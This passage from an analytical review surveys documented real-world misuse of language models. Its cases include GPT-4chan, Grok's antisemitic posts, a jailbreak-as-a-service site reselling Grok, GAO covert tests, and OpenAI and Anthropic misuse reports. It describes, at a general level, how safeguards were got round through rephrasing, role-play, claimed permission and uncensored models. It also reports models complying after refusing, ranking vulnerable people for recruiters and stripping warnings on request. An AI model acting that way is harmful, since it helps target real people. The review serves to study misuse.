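Harassment is even further from what these trials measured. Its effects include fear, distress and withdrawal from public life, and a threat can frighten someone without persuading them of anything. None of the trials recorded harm to people attacked by machine-written abuse. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the misuse of models for misinformation and includes a category for victims, but the victims in it are AI systems that check facts. Researchers could hardly send abuse to unsuspecting people to measure the harm, but they could interview people who have already received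 machine-written abuse and compare their experiences with those of people abused by human writers.

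## Reports of jailbroken and unrestricted models in use

Some machine-written abuse and fraud has already reached people outside experiments. The documented cases differ in who chose the target and what information the model had about it, and few involved an elaborate jailbreak.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board (The Gradient, 2022). This hateful forum also supplied many of the speakers in PersonaHate. GPT-J had no safety training, so Kilcher didn't need a jailbreak. Bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, wrote about 15,000 posts on the board in one day and more than 30,000 in all. According to The Next Web, the first 15,000 made up over 10 per cent of the board's posts that day.

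Kilcher chose the board but did not name a group to attack. The groups GPT-4chan attacked came from its training posts and presumably also from the threads it was answering. One person who typed only "hi" into a public version reported getting a rant about illegal immigrants and Black Americans. A model like this would be useful to an attacker who wants abuse in bulk against anyone, but not to one with a particular victim in mind.

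The bots blended in fairly well. One attracted suspicion, partly because it kept posting empty replies without an image, but Kilcher said most users didn't notice that nine others were running at the same time. This is weak evidence that the text would have blended in elsewhere, because the board already had so much hate. Most readers were also not targets of the abuse, and many agreed with it, so the groups it attacked may have seen little of it.

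Kilcher argued that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm and that existing models could have produced the same text. The Gradient replied that a model already tuned for hate saves work for anyone who wants to build a bot to target a person or group. The Gradient's argument seems stronger, because Kilcher also released the finished model. Anyone could use it as a chatbot on a website, and people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that hosted it, disabled access. There is no public record of what most of them did with it.

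### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and it needed no conventional jailbreak to do so. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update had introduced old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts*.

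The Decoder also links the posts to Grok's standing instructions, which had encouraged politically incorrect comments if they seemed well sourced. xAI later deleted that instruction. Musk blamed users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But The Decoder noted in another article that observers had found antisemitic replies that no user had clearly prompted. It is hard to name one person who chose Jews as the target, because some users provoked the chatbot, other people's posts supplied hostile material, and xAI's changes made Grok more likely to repeat it.

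xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true in the sense that nobody had altered the weights, but the same weights had produced much less of this material under other instructions. The personas in PersonaHate seem to have had a similar effect on how much hate models wrote about Jews.

The incident fits less well with the swapped-target tests, in which Jews were among the best-protected groups. Those tests used other companies' models, so the results don't directly conflict. Still, a group's protection under one set of instructions may not reliably predict its protection after the operator changes them.

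### Jailbreaks for sale

*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published by the security company ThreatDown in August 2026, found that Kriminal, a website that advertises an AI with no filters, adds a jailbreak prompt to each request and passes it to commercial models, mainly Grok. Kriminal's customers therefore don't need to know how to jailbreak a model. Paid plans cost between $12.99 and $99 a month.

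Kriminal's customers choose the target, and the service sells dossiers compiled from public sources for $0.55 to $0.90 each. Its most expensive plan also includes a persona for "social engineering", or manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants. A dossier costs 18 to 30 times as much as personalising one email did in the university phishing trial, though it may contain far more information. For fraud against one person, personal details combined with a compliant model could be more useful than the jailbreak alone.

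Two pieces of evidence suggest that Kriminal uses Grok. The website's code lists xAI as the main provider, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when researchers asked it to drop its persona. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd treats the agreement between the two as strong confirmation. They agree on the company, but the code lists versions of Grok 3, not Grok 4. The code is better evidence because chatbots are often wrong about which model they are. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but it doesn't show how Kriminal got access to it.

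Kriminal may be a small business. It claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user, and even those figures are unverified. ThreatDown documents what the site sells but doesn't identify any victims. Similar services existed earlier. In 2025 The Record reported on tools sold under the name WormGPT, and a researcher at the security company Darktrace described an emerging market in "jailbreak-as-a-service".

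Attackers can also get past the safeguards of mainstream chatbots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards activated every time, but investigators got round them with common techniques. GAO gave each chatbot only one scenario and did not test differences between groups, so its results show that current safeguards can fail, but not how often or whether they fail more for some targets.

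Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined how criminals used AI in computer attacks and found that simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get a model's help. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. These cases all involved attacks on computers, and models may well be stricter about hate or threats.

### Operations found by AI companies

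OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse they have detected on their own services. The table describes two cases involving ChatGPT from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and six involving Claude from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Operation | People targeted | Information used | Model's response |
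|---|---|---|---|
| Smear campaign in Japan | Sanae Takaichi, soon to be prime minister | A six-part plan | Refused |
| Romance scam, probably from Cambodia | Young men in Indonesia | Interests such as golf, used to place adverts | No refusal reported |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | The activist's contacts | About 8,400 of the activist's posts | No refusal reported |
| Chinese police work against dissent | Ten private citizens | A weekly security report | Refused, then complied after re-prompting |
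| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | People the user wanted to name as militants | Prepared talking points | Refused to name them |
| Election platform in Malaysia | A politician and civil-society groups | False allegations, with census and voter data for choosing readers | Refused some requests |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Opponents of the Awami League party | Readers' politics and limited literacy | No refusal reported |
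| Recruitment of informants in Syria | People with access to Uyghur fighters | Messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups | Helped, but declined some requests |

#### What happened after a refusal

Operations often continued in altered form after a model refused to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. In the Central African case, when Claude would not name people as militants, the user attributed the accusations to anonymous sources. The Malaysian operators negotiated milder wording.

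The Chinese police case is closer to what jailbreak tests measure, because the user overcame a refusal by rephrasing the request. Claude then produced guidance naming ten citizens for measures such as coercive questioning. In a related case, a security bureau told Claude to play a state intelligence analyst, and it complied over many sessions. Role-play was one of the most effective methods in the MLCommons tests, though Anthropic doesn't say how much difference it made in the security bureau's case.

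Disclaimers didn't give victims much protection either. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. This material would not have been counted in a compliance rate that left out partial refusals.

#### Who chose the target

Users chose the targeted group or cause in all eight cases, which matches the usual assumption in the experiments, but they sometimes relied on the model to choose individuals. Anthropic describes an Iranian unit that used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In the Syrian operation, the user already knew which community to target but not which of its members were vulnerable. Claude scored possible recruits by how approachable they seemed, using signs such as money trouble or separation from family.

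A model could refuse every request for abuse and still sort real people into lists for someone who means them harm. Swapped-target tests can't detect this kind of help. Forced-choice tests come slightly closer to detecting it, but they provide no information about individuals.

#### What context added

The impersonation case resembles a danger that Weidinger and colleagues anticipated in 2021. People linked to an Iranian opposition movement had Claude read the activist's posts, copy their style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved.

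The operators supplied the information, which they had collected before asking for any deceptive text. This fits the suggestion from the phishing trials that personal details help most with impersonation. But Anthropic doesn't report how many contacts believed the messages, or how many would have believed a cruder imitation.

Other operators tailored text to broad audiences, much as the disinformation experiments did. The person behind the Bangladeshi operation asked for stories simple enough for "village people" and generated at least 300 of them. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible interest.

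Every message in the persuasion trials had a guaranteed reader, but real operations have to find readers. OpenAI observed that posts from a single AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on how popular the posting account was. None of the videos it found from the campaign against Takaichi had more than four views. Propagandists may therefore gain more from a popular account than from a better jailbreak or more closely tailored text.

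#### Harassment and damage to reputations

The user who made the Takaichi request also described operations against Chinese dissidents, including a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the activist Jie Lijian. OpenAI found matching posts from August 2023, but ChatGPT's documented role was editing later reports on the operations. The user also described posting abusive replies to provoke another dissident into arguing, then filing thousands of complaints about the dissident's answers. A model could write the abusive replies, but the tactic also needs fake accounts and people to run them.

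Some recent operations have attacked a country's reputation, as in the experiment that changed the country in a false story. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian campaign against Ukraine in Latin America that used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. The campaign also ran a sham research centre, whose local staff seem to have written much of its material in good faith. Their work made the centre more credible than generated text alone might have.

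### Abuse that goes unreported

Case studies can't show how often refusals succeed, because they leave out every attempt that the company missed or chose not to publish. Anthropic (2025) called its examples representative of broader patterns, but had selected them because they clearly illustrated trends. In 2026 it said that its published cases were not typical misuse. Large operations with many accounts are probably easier to detect than one person threatening a former colleague, and they make more interesting reading. The prominence of governments in these reports is therefore poor evidence that governments are responsible for most abuse.

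It is also hard to connect a published text with the model that wrote it. Anthropic can watch an operation being prepared but can't track it once the content leaves its service. OpenAI concluded that the posts about Takaichi probably didn't come from its models, so other models or people could have written them. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes locally hosted Chinese models as the likely source.

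Misuse of downloaded models is even harder to trace, because no company keeps a record of the requests. Users can also remove refusal from these models altogether, so the most thorough jailbreaks are the ones that leave the least evidence. If someone wrote threats with an abliterated model on a home computer, the case would not appear in any company's misuse report, and the victim would probably have no way of knowing that a model had written them.
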